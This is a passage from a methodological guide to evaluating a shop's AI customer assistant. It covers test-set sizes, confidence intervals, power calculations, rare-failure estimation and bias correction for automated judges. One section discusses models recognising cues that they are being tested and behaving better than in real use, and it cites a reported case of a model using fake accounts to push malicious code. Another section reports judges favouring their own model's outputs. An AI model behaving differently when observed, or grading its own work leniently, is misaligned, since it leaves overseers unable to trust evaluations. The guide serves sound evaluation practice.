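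The shop can avoid this kind of argument by running about 50 cases through both its test software and the live chat window on the same day, then comparing the replies case by case. It should use a logged-in test account, since the assistant may see a customer's order history only after login, and check that the output filter is on in both places.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises cues that it is being tested, and GPT-5.2's success at spotting conventional tests suggests that such cues are common. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI over why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in safety tests. The cause could be improved training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Either would lead to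 good behaviour in the test, so more tests of the same kind can't separate them, but only improved training gives much reason to expect good behaviour in use.

An evaluator can also change the cues while keeping the task the same. The shop might write 50 requests for refunds that its rules don't allow and prepare each in two versions. One comes from "Test Customer" with order number 12345, and the other has a believable name, a real-looking order and a plausible history in the test database. If the assistant refuses more often in the first version, its score on obviously artificial cases overstates how well it handles realistic ones. If it behaves the same in both, those particular cues made no difference in this test, though the model may still be responding to others.

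Whether the assistant recognizes a test probably matters less for a question about a delivery date, where it has little reason to answer differently, than for a request that might lead it to break a rule. For requests that might lead to rule-breaking, the shop should give most weight to real customer conversations that it labels afterward, because the assistant wasn't being tested when it replied.

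## How many test cases are enough

Staff have to check every test case they write and read every conversation they label, so the shop needs to know when it can stop. IMDA says there is no fixed number, but suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more edge cases for riskier applications. It also suggests starting with a small set to catch early problems. Thirty cases are plenty for that, since a fault that affects one request in ten has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in a random set of 30.

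Whether those numbers are enough for anything else depends on the decision. The shop might want to estimate its pass rate, find out whether a new version is better, or rule out a dangerous failure. For random, independent cases, the suggested sizes offer this much:

| Test cases | 95% interval if 90% pass | Smallest gain the test will usually detect | Failure rates it rules out if nothing fails |
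|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% to 97% | none | above 9.5% |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | none | above 5.8% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 9 points | above 3.0% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 6 points | above 1.5% |

The third column assumes that both versions run on the same cases and disagree on a tenth of them. Fifty cases will usually separate a good assistant from a terrible one, but they can't show whether a new version is slightly better or whether a failure happens less than once in a hundred requests.

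### The interval around 47 passes in 50

Suppose the assistant passes 47 of 50 cases about returns, or 94%. The simple formula gives a standard error of √(0.94 × 0.06 / 50), or about 3.4 points, and a 95% interval from 87.4% to an impossible 100.6%. Capping the interval at 100% would not fix the lower end, which is also too high.

Statisticians call this formula the normal approximation because it assumes that the scores of repeated tests would form a bell curve around the true pass rate. It also estimates the width of that curve from the observed score, so a test that scores high by luck looks more precise than it is. If the true pass rate is 94%, about 19% of 50-case tests will have one failure or none. The interval starts at 94.1% with one failure and has zero width at 100% with none, so it misses the true rate in both cases. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate only about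 81% of the time.

The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but works out its width separately for each pass rate that might be true. It includes every rate p for which:

|0.94 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / 50)

The Wilson interval for a score of 94% runs from about 84% to 98%, because these are the lowest and highest true rates for which 94% is within 1.96 standard errors. The standard error would be 5.2 points at a true rate of 83.8% and 2.0 points at 97.9%.

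The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval does not use the bell-curve approximation. Its lower end is the pass rate at which 47 or more passes would happen 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 47 or fewer would. For independent cases, its coverage is at least 95% and usually higher, so the interval tends to be wider than necessary.

The Bayesian beta-binomial method starts by treating every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. It then weights each rate by the chance that it would produce 47 passes and 3 failures. The result is a beta distribution with parameters 48 and 4 (the passes plus one and the failures plus one), and its middle 95% is the credible interval. The starting assumption has little influence with 50 cases but would have a lot with five.

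| Method | 95% interval for 47 passes in 50 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 87.4% to 100.6% |
| Wilson | 83.8% to 97.9% |
| Exact binomial | 83.5% to 98.7% |
| Beta-binomial | 83.8% to 97.8% |

The last three are so similar that the choice between them hardly matters here. But if the shop requires convincing evidence of a pass rate above 85%, its results meet that requirement only under the normal approximation.

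### What the simulations found

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated results. The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the mathematical basis of the normal approximation. They picked true pass rates at random between 0% and 100%, generated 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 cases, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 cases, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

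The bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws cases at random from the results, also fell short of its stated coverage. If all 50 cases pass, every redrawn set passes, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width. The Wilson and beta-binomial intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at every sample size.

Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't name a sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe, because it depends too much on the circumstances. They also warn that a large benchmark doesn't help if the evaluator draws conclusions about small parts of it. The shop's coverage table has this problem. A cell with ten passes out of ten has a Wilson interval of 72% to 100%.

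Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports a wider set of simulations, which determine the methods that a free Python library called evalstats chooses for its users. (The library also corrects scores from automated judges.) For pass-or-fail results, the simulations used 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, and also drew small random samples from the results of real benchmarks. The share of 95% intervals that contained the true rate was:

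| Test cases | Normal approximation | Bootstrap | Wilson | Bootstrap on real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 85.5% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% | 90.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% | 93.6% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 cases. The bootstrap looks better in the last column than this warning suggests, probably because many of the pass rates Arawjo invented were close to 0% or 100%, where the bootstrap does worst. But an assistant that is ready to launch should have a pass rate close to 100%, so the shop should take the warning seriously.

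McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, call the bootstrap a common way to calculate intervals, and Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) recommends it for tests that collect several outputs per input. Indeed's advice doesn't directly contradict Arawjo's, because Arawjo's published simulations cover only tests with one run per case.

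evalstats reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 cases. Arawjo needed some cutoff and says the simulations only loosely informed this one, so having 15 cases doesn't make a test adequate. Even if all 15 pass, that rules out only failure rates above 18%.

The two papers disagree about how to compare versions on the same cases. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that estimates both pass rates and the correlation between the versions' results. Arawjo reports that the method deteriorates beyond about 125 cases. At 100 cases its coverage was still 95.7%, although it fell to 89% in the worst simulated situation. The likely cause is that the software draws 10,000 combinations of pass rates and correlation at random and gives more weight to those that fit the results, but fewer of them fit as the test grows. If so, a better search for combinations would fix the problem.

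Arawjo prefers a method by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before applying the ordinary paired formula. Its coverage never fell below 91.7%. For the shop's earlier comparison, where version B won 14 disagreements and version A won 6, the method gives an interval from −0.6 to +8.5 points, slightly wider than the ordinary formula's.

The two papers largely agree about single pass rates. Both find that the normal approximation and the bootstrap are overconfident on small tests, and both recommend the Wilson interval. The beta-binomial method also did well on average in both sets of simulations. The shop can therefore use Wilson intervals for any pass rate it reports, since they also work for large tests and take no extra effort.

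These single-rate intervals all ignore clustering, which more than tripled the typical variation in Qiu's maths scores. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than these binomial calculations predict, especially for applications that carry out tasks.

### Detecting a four-point improvement

Before comparing two versions, the shop can calculate the test's power, which is the chance of getting a statistically significant result if a real difference of a given size exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. McKinney and colleagues advise researchers to do this calculation before a study, starting from the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

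Suppose version A's true pass rate is 85% and version B's is 89%. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* gives a formula for the number of cases when both versions run on the same ones:

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² / δ²

Here δ is the gap between the versions and d is the share of cases on which they disagree. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In the earlier comparison the versions disagreed on 10% of cases, so:

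n = (1.96 × √0.10 + 0.84 × √(0.10 − 0.0016))² / 0.0016 ≈ 490

If each version had its own set of cases, each set would need about 1,110. The shop's 200 shared cases had only about a 43% chance of detecting the improvement, so the inconclusive 14-to-6 result isn't surprising.

The number of cases needed depends heavily on how often the versions disagree, which the shop can estimate from a pilot. If they disagreed on 5% of cases, 240 would be enough, while at 20% the shop would need about 980. Smaller improvements also take more cases to detect. At the original 10% disagreement rate, detecting a two-point improvement would take nearly 2,000.

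The formula also shows why 50 cases usually can't detect any gain at that disagreement rate. The shop would expect only five disagreements, and even if version B won all five, a 5–0 split in either direction would happen by chance 6.25% of the time.

Significant results from a test with low power also tend to exaggerate the true effect. With 20 disagreements in 200 cases, the split must be at least 15 to 5 to be significant, a gain of five points. If the true gain is four points, every significant result with that number of disagreements overstates it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Card and colleagues, who found both low power and exaggerated effects in tests of language software.

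The shop can also increase power by running each case several times. In the earlier example, luck accounted for about 0.072 of the 0.098 variance in the difference scores. With five trials per case for each version, about 200 cases, rather than 490, would give 80% power. That takes 1,000 runs of each version, so it makes sense only if writing cases is expensive compared with running them.

Extra trials help much less if the versions' relative performance differs from case to case. Suppose version B is reliably better at refunds and worse at orders. Repeating a refund case confirms that B is better at that case, but doesn't show whether a different selection of cases would favour A. If luck accounted for only 0.020 of the variance, five trials per case would reduce the requirement from 490 cases to about 400, and unlimited trials would reduce it to about 385.

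In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a language model revised the software around it in 27 separate series, and the study compared scores on a set of games before and after. The gains varied so much between series that unlimited repeat runs would have lowered the smallest detectable average gain only from about 6.7 points to 5.9. About eight more series would have lowered it as much. Running every version ten times instead of once would have cost about $145,000 more.

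When scores vary mostly by chance from one response to the next, collecting more responses per question can greatly reduce the smallest difference an evaluation can detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an example from Miller in which that difference fell from 13.2% to 7.5%.

Some published calculations give only the number of runs needed, not the number of test cases. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* calculates that detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs of each version for 80% power and 15 runs for 95%. These run counts are for detecting a difference in benchmark accuracy, so they are of little use for judging which version would do better on new tasks.

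### Ruling out a failure

If the assistant fails a share p of requests, the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose all of them do pass. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 cases this gives about 5.8%, and for 200 about 1.5%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answers and is easier to remember. The bound puts the whole 5% risk of error at one end because the shop only wants to know how high the failure rate could be. The exact two-sided interval puts 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit for 50 cases without a failure is 7.1%.

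The same formula gives the number of cases a test needs. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more, the shop needs 299 cases without a failure, and for 0.1% it needs 2,995. To allow one failure and still rule out 1%, it needs 473 cases. Staff have to choose between these plans before the test. If they start with 299 cases and add more only after seeing a failure, they raise the chance that a bad assistant passes. After fixing a fault, they need 299 new cases to claim the same bound.

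A hard gate, which a system fails if it mishandles even one case, is less strict than it sounds if it has few cases. An assistant that mishandles 2% of requests for dangerous advice has a 36% chance of passing a gate of 50 such requests. A pass is also evidence only about requests like those in the gate, so passing on 50 obvious requests for dangerous advice shows little about how the assistant handles indirect ones.

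Putting an upper limit on one failure rate takes far fewer test cases than comparing two rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that detecting a fall in a model's rate of harmful replies from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,670 prompts per model. A test using HarmBench's 400 harmful requests would have only about a 19% chance of detecting it. But if a model gave no harmful replies to 400 independent prompts, we could rule out a rate above about 0.75%.

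### Where the 10,000-prompt figure comes from

The same reasoning shows why IMDA's 10,000 prompts are too few to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence:

1 − 0.9999ⁿ = 0.9999, so n = ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,000

IMDA gives its figure in a footnote that cites the main report on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which AI Verify Foundation published a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI. The article gives the same figure "per risk category" but doesn't show how Mohiuddin calculated it. He may have divided one by 0.0001, which gives the number of prompts at which a tester would expect one failure on average. But with an average of one failure, about 37% of such tests would produce no failures.

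A team that runs 10,000 prompts and sees no failures can rule out failure rates above about 0.03% at 95% confidence, but it would be wrong to conclude that the rate is below 0.01%. Ruling out rates above 0.01% would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure. Most testers in the pilot used only a few hundred test cases. Three hundred cases without a failure rule out only rates above about 1%, which would still allow up to 500 failures in a month with 50,000 conversations.

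### Failures too rare to sample

At the earlier figure of £5 per case, the shop would pay £150,000 to write and check 30,000 cases. A rule that sends any message about smoke or fire to a member of staff would be much cheaper, and would cover the customer whose phone charger is smoking. Where no simple rule exists, testers can search for failures directly by trying many risky requests and varying those that nearly cause a failure.

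A search for failures can show that a failure exists and help the developers fix its cause, but it can't show how often customers will encounter it. If testers try 2,000 hostile prompts and 12 succeed, the 0.6% success rate depends on the testers' skill and on which prompts they chose. A more skilful team might get 6% from the same assistant. Finding no failures isn't evidence that the failure rate is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that a method which searches for inputs that trigger a rare output often finds none for the rarest outputs, and so wrongly estimates their probability as zero.

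The shop can sometimes estimate how often a known fault occurs by measuring how often the situation that triggers it arises. Suppose staff find that the assistant mishandles 30% of messages about overheating chargers, and that one in 10,000 logged conversations contains such a message. The failure then happens in about three conversations in 100,000, or once or twice a month. This estimate doesn't cover faults that the search missed.

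Staff can also oversample risky conversations and correct for it. Suppose a keyword filter picks out 500 of the month's 50,000 conversations as possible safety problems, and staff read all 500 and find ten serious failures. The overall rate is then at least one in 5,000 conversations, but the filter may have missed some failures. If staff also read 300 random conversations from the other 49,500 and find no failures, the 95% upper bound is still nearly 500 failures among the 49,500. The correction works well only if the filter catches almost every serious failure, and staff would have to read many more of the other conversations to confirm that it does.

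Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's replies. Evaluators sample from an altered model that fails more often, then weight each failure by the normal model's probability of producing it divided by the altered model's. Suppose the altered model gives a particular harmful reply one time in ten and the normal model gives it one time in 100,000. Each such reply counts as 0.0001 of a failure. In 1,000 samples, about 100 harmful replies would add up to 0.01 of a failure, and dividing by 1,000 gives the normal model's rate of one in 100,000.

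This estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces some of the normal model's failures. Suppose the normal model gives a second harmful reply one time in 10,000, but the altered model gives it only one time in a million. A sample of 1,000 replies from the altered model will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be 11 times too low. If it appears once, it will count as 100 failures, and the estimated failure rate will jump to about 10%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and looks for altered models that make every way of failing more likely by a similar factor.

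Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many replies with the original model instead of an altered one. They regularly shift effort towards the unfinished replies that seem, from the model's internal activity, most likely to end in a failure. In their experiments, this gave more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling. A shop that rents its model probably can't see the model's internal activity. None of these methods would find a failure that starts with an outdated help page.

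Evaluators can also extrapolate to requests that nobody has tested. Suppose they estimate the chance of a harmful reply to each of 10,000 requests and find that it is above one in a million for 100 requests, above one in 100,000 for ten and above one in 10,000 for one. If the pattern continues, a set of 100,000 requests should include about one with a chance above one in 1,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to make such predictions from its importance-sampling estimates.

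Such a forecast could show the shop that a small test has probably missed the worst requests. But it assumes that future requests will come from the same population and that the pattern will continue beyond the data. If the shop starts selling electric blankets next winter, customers will ask about dangers that weren't in the original sample, and the forecast won't cover them.

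## Whether automated graders can replace human labels

Ruling out a failure rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 replies, far more than the shop's staff could read. An automated judge could score them in an afternoon for perhaps a penny each, but scoring more replies wouldn't remove any bias in its verdicts.

Evaluators disagree about when automated graders can replace human labels. Some would accept an automated grader once it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Others would use one only if its results are corrected with a sample of human labels, or would keep human graders wherever mistakes are dangerous.

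### Judges as substitutes for people

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) promoted LLM judges as a cheaper alternative to collecting human preferences. GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) notes that two people agreed with each other about as often.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) later turned this comparison into a formal test. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each person in turn and compares how well the judge and that person match the others' labels. The judge can replace people if it does well enough against at least half of them, after an allowance for its lower cost.

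*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for items labelled by different people. The test replaces one of the three human labels on each item with the judge's label and checks whether agreement stays nearly as high. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each judge. Every judge passed on one dataset and none passed on four others, so a judge's success on other datasets is weak evidence that it can grade the shop's replies.

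The strongest evidence for keeping human labels comes from medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. In another study, the best of five automated judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, concludes that automated judges should complement experts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts replacing human raters in low-stakes settings with well-defined criteria, but treats expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health.

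Human grading also has problems. *EuroExec* (2026) notes that a new batch of experts would give different numbers, and that an organisation may lose access to the original ones. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) cites research in which automated judges were sometimes more stable than individual raters. Still, a hard gate of 299 dangerous requests is small enough for staff to read every reply, and an automated judge there could miss the one failure that matters while saving little.

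### Why high agreement doesn't remove bias

Suppose staff and a judge both score 100 replies:

| | Staff pass | Staff fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 84 | 8 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 6 |

The judge and staff agree on 90 of 100 replies. The judge passes 8 replies that staff fail and fails 2 that staff pass, so its pass rate is 92% compared with 86% for staff, a bias of 6 percentage points. Five errors in each direction would give the same 90% agreement and no bias, because agreement depends on the total number of errors and bias depends on the difference between the two counts.

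Agreement also looks high when most replies are good. A judge that passed everything would agree with staff 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often each side passes a reply, chance agreement is 0.92 × 0.86 + 0.08 × 0.14 = 0.8024, or about 80%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.8024) / (1 − 0.8024), or about 0.49. The table also shows that the judge caught only 6 of the 14 bad replies, which can't be determined from the agreement rate or kappa alone.

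Even a judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other can be biased. Suppose 86% of replies are good and each staff member mislabels 5% of all replies, failing good replies as often as they pass bad ones. The judge also mislabels 5%, but always by passing a bad reply. If their errors are otherwise independent, the judge will agree with a staff member on about 92% of replies, while two staff members will agree on about 91%. The judge looks like a slightly better grader, yet its pass rate will be 91%, five points too high. A replacement test is useful for deciding who should label individual replies, but passing it doesn't show that the judge's pass rate is accurate enough to report.

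### How a judge creates a false winner

If a judge makes the same kinds of error on every version of the assistant, it usually shrinks the measured differences between them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge that passes 90% of good replies and 30% of bad ones. An assistant with a true success rate of 80% would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, and one with a true rate of 90% would score 84%. The better assistant still scores higher, but the real ten-point gain appears as six points.

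An automated judge can rank two versions in the wrong order when its error rates differ between them. Suppose version A gives good replies in 88% of cases and version B in 84%, but B's bad replies are long and confident. The judge wrongly passes a bad reply in 2% of A's cases and 9% of B's, and wrongly fails a good reply in 1% of cases for each. A then scores 89% and B scores 92%, even though B gives fewer good replies.

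Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal on real biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of a Mistral Large judge put it 12.7 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Correcting both models' scores with the same estimate of the judge's error rates widened this false deficit to 33 points. Using separate human labels for each model restored the correct order but overestimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. The shop should therefore have people label replies from both versions, and should distrust even a corrected comparison if the judge can barely distinguish good replies from bad ones.

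### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For the shop, the method starts from an identity:

average human score = average judge score + average of (human score − judge score)

A large set of judged replies gives a precise estimate of the average judge score. A random sample with human labels gives the average difference, which corrects the judge's bias without anyone having to know its cause. If the two samples are separate:

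corrected estimate = J + D

standard error = √(variance of judge scores / N + variance of differences / n)

J is the judge's average on N replies, and D is the average human-minus-judge difference on n labelled ones.

Suppose the judge passes 92% of 1,000 replies, and the table above comes from another 100 drawn at random from the same traffic. The difference is −1 for eight replies, +1 for two and 0 for the rest, so D is −6 points:

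- corrected estimate: 92% − 6% = 86%
- variance of judge scores: 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736
- variance of differences: 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964
- standard error: √(0.0736 / 1,000 + 0.0964 / 100) ≈ 3.2 points
- 95% interval: 86% ± 6.3 points, or about 80% to 92%

The 100 human labels alone would give 86% plus or minus 6.8 points, so the 1,000 judge scores add about as much information as 16 more human labels. Having the judge score 100,000 replies would reduce the margin only to 6.1 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's errors.

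The correction still matters even though the 8-to-2 split isn't statistically significant. The data are also consistent with a bias of 12 points, which the raw interval of 90% to 94% doesn't account for. The corrected interval is itself approximate because there are only ten disagreements.

A poor judge can make this simple correction less precise than using the human labels alone. If the judge had made 11 errors one way and 5 the other, the estimate would still be 86%, but the margin would grow to 7.9 points. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ:

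estimate = human average + λ × (judge average on the large set − judge average on the labelled set)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weight for pass-or-fail scores, which is about 0.6 for the shop.

Lee and colleagues prefer an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which uses the shares of good and bad replies that the judge classifies correctly. Here those shares are 84/86 and 6/14, and the estimate is:

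(0.92 + 6/14 − 1) / (84/86 + 6/14 − 1) ≈ 86%

The results differ mainly in precision:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 replies | 92% | 90.3% to 93.7% |
| Staff alone, 100 replies | 86% | 79.2% to 92.8% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 86% | 79.7% to 92.3% |
| PPI++ | 86% | 80.1% to 91.9% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 86% | 74% to 98% |

The last interval is so wide because the formula divides by a small number when the judge misses many bad replies. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the labelled replies are a random sample.

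### The evalstats experiments

The September 2026 paper on evalstats tested what happens when researchers check agreement and then run ordinary statistics on raw judge scores. Arawjo simulated judges with various biases scoring equally good versions, so any significant difference was a false positive. For ratings on a five-point scale, the false-positive rate was highest when common agreement statistics were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often called "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias can look significant when a judge's scores have little random noise.

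For pass-or-fail scores, higher kappa reduced the false-positive rate, but at a kappa of 0.81 the rate was still about 37% instead of the intended 5%. These rates depend on the biases in the simulations, and unbiased judges produced about 5%. A high agreement score therefore can't rule out a false result, but the simulations don't estimate how many published findings are false.

Arawjo measures a judge's usefulness by ρ², the squared correlation between human and judge scores. With n labelled replies out of N in total, the number of human labels that would give the same precision is roughly:

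effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Arawjo recommends a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using one below 0.2. In the simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 let human labels give the same precision as about 1.5 times as many labels without a judge. The shop's judge has a ρ² of 0.27, so with PPI++ the shop's 100 human labels give about the same precision as 132 would alone. Even with unlimited judge scores, a margin of three points would take about 375 human labels, compared with 514 without the judge. Saving about a quarter of the labelling may not justify the work of building and checking a judge.

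In a demonstration with real data, Arawjo had six models score 860 essays on four topics by students learning English, then averaged the models' scores. On 30 essays per topic, the averaged scores had a kappa of 0.66 with trained raters, conventionally "substantial agreement". The uncorrected averages differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), with significant differences in three of the six pairs of topics, but the raters' scores for all 860 essays did not differ significantly (p = 0.47). The models had mainly overrated essays about being busy. After correction, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples of labelled essays, the overall test was significant in only 5% of them.

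A biased judge can also hide a real gain. In a synthetic example, a judge that favoured long replies scored a plainer writing style 0.08 points lower out of 25. Correcting the estimate with 15 human labels per style put the plainer style 1.43 points ahead. The shop could face the same problem if it shortened its assistant's replies.

### Judges that favour their own model

A judge may also be lenient towards replies from the model it is built on. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge their own and each other's work against lists of yes-or-no criteria. For two of the benchmarks, software could check every verdict, so the higher marks models gave their own work couldn't be explained by that work being better.

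On programming problems, eight of the 12 judges were significantly more likely to wrongly pass their own failures than those of unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 78% more likely, and GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely, although GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. This may be partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, but GPT-5 was still 7 to 15 times as likely to pass its own failures in three of four groups of replies sorted by how hard they were to judge. On a separate instruction-following test, the bias was much smaller and statistically significant for only two judges.

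On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored itself about four points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for how strictly it grades overall. Llama judges showed no such preference there. In the instruction-following test, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

If the shop is choosing between an assistant built on GPT-5 and one built on a Claude model, it should use a judge from a third model family.

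### Choosing which replies people label

The correction relies on the labelled replies being a random sample of those in the test. If staff label only the replies on which judges disagree, they will fix the most doubtful verdicts but overestimate how often the judge is wrong. They can label more of the doubtful replies if they weight the results, as they would for risky conversations.

To compare two versions, staff should label both versions' replies to the same randomly chosen requests, without seeing which version wrote each reply or how the judge graded it. This keeps the comparison paired and prevents the judge's grades from influencing the human labels.

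The shop also needs a separate set of replies for developing the judge, just as it keeps test cases from the assistant's developers. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the labelled data. If staff rewrite the judge's instructions to fix its mistakes on the labelled replies, the correction will be too small.

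Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each version, and the 15-case minimum in evalstats applies to labels too. Thirty labels may keep the method stable, but they would leave the shop with a margin of about 11 points.

### When people disagree

Suppose two staff members independently label the same 100 replies. They agree that 82 pass and 10 fail, and they disagree on the other 8. The pass rate is 82% if a reply needs both approvals and 90% if it needs only one. Correcting the automated judge cannot determine which rate the shop should use.

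Staff should first find out why they disagree. If one counted the 30 days from purchase and the other from delivery, the returns policy can settle it, and they should relabel every affected reply. If they disagree about whether a reply sounds rude, the shop might use the majority label from three people and report how often all three agreed. Arawjo advises using automated judges only when people can reach substantial agreement, because the correction can't resolve disagreement between people.

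A majority can also hide a consistent minority view. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that followed the larger of two groups often passed the replacement test even though the smaller group had different standards. If older customers find a casual tone disrespectful, the shop could collect labels from them separately and check the judge against those. The correction also can't detect mistakes that all the labellers share. If all the staff misremember the returns deadline, the corrected score will measure agreement with their mistake.

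### Rechecking after a change

When the shop replaces its judge, it can run the new one on the replies staff have already labelled, without paying for more labels. It also has to rescore the large set, because scores from the old and new judges aren't comparable.

Staff have to label some of the replies from each new version of the assistant, because Fiedler's results show that it is risky to assume a judge's error rates will carry over from one model to another.

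The size of the bias can change even if neither the assistant's model nor the judge does. Suppose difficult refund requests after Christmas raise the share of bad replies from 14% to 25%. If the judge still passes 84/86 of good replies and 8/14 of bad ones, it will pass about 87.5% overall. Subtracting the old six-point bias would give 81.5%, but the true rate is 75%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give the right answer here, because the judge's error rates on good and bad replies haven't changed. But harder requests may also lead to mistakes that are harder to spot, so the shop should label a new random sample in January before relying on either correction.

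## What an evaluation report should disclose

Once staff have graded the replies and corrected for the judge's errors, the shop has to decide how much to tell the people who will rely on the result. If another retailer wants to license the assistant, for example, the shop could say only that the assistant passed, give the score with a confidence interval, or provide enough detail for the retailer's analyst to redo the calculation.

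A pass is the easiest result to act on, and many people who rely on evaluations aren't statisticians. But it means little unless they know the pass mark and the test cases, both of which the developer usually chose. A confidence interval shows how much the score could vary by chance, though readers still have to trust that the developer sampled and graded fairly. An analyst with the full data can find mistakes that a published interval hides, such as counting five runs of 200 cases as 1,000 cases. However, preparing the data takes time, and releasing it could expose customers' messages or the test cases.

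*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends as much transparency as possible by default, in proportion to the system's potential impact. At a minimum, evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the method, the system and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. The shop could publish all of this without revealing any customer messages or test cases, so privacy does not justify reporting only that the system passed.

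### What evaluators report now

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 16%, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo describes this finding too broadly, writing that only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers "report any statistics". The papers came from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, so the figure doesn't cover companies' own reports, private tests of applications or anything more recent. The figure is also approximate, because when a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 across the review's questions, where 1 would be perfect.

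AI developers now publish error bars more often, but the bars are easy to misread. According to Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, most extend only one standard error either side of the score. For the shop's 89%, that would be about 87% to 91%, and ranges calculated this way contain the true value only about 68% of the time. The 95% interval is 85% to 93%. Many developers don't label their bars. The only report with 95% intervals that Arawjo came across was from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI.

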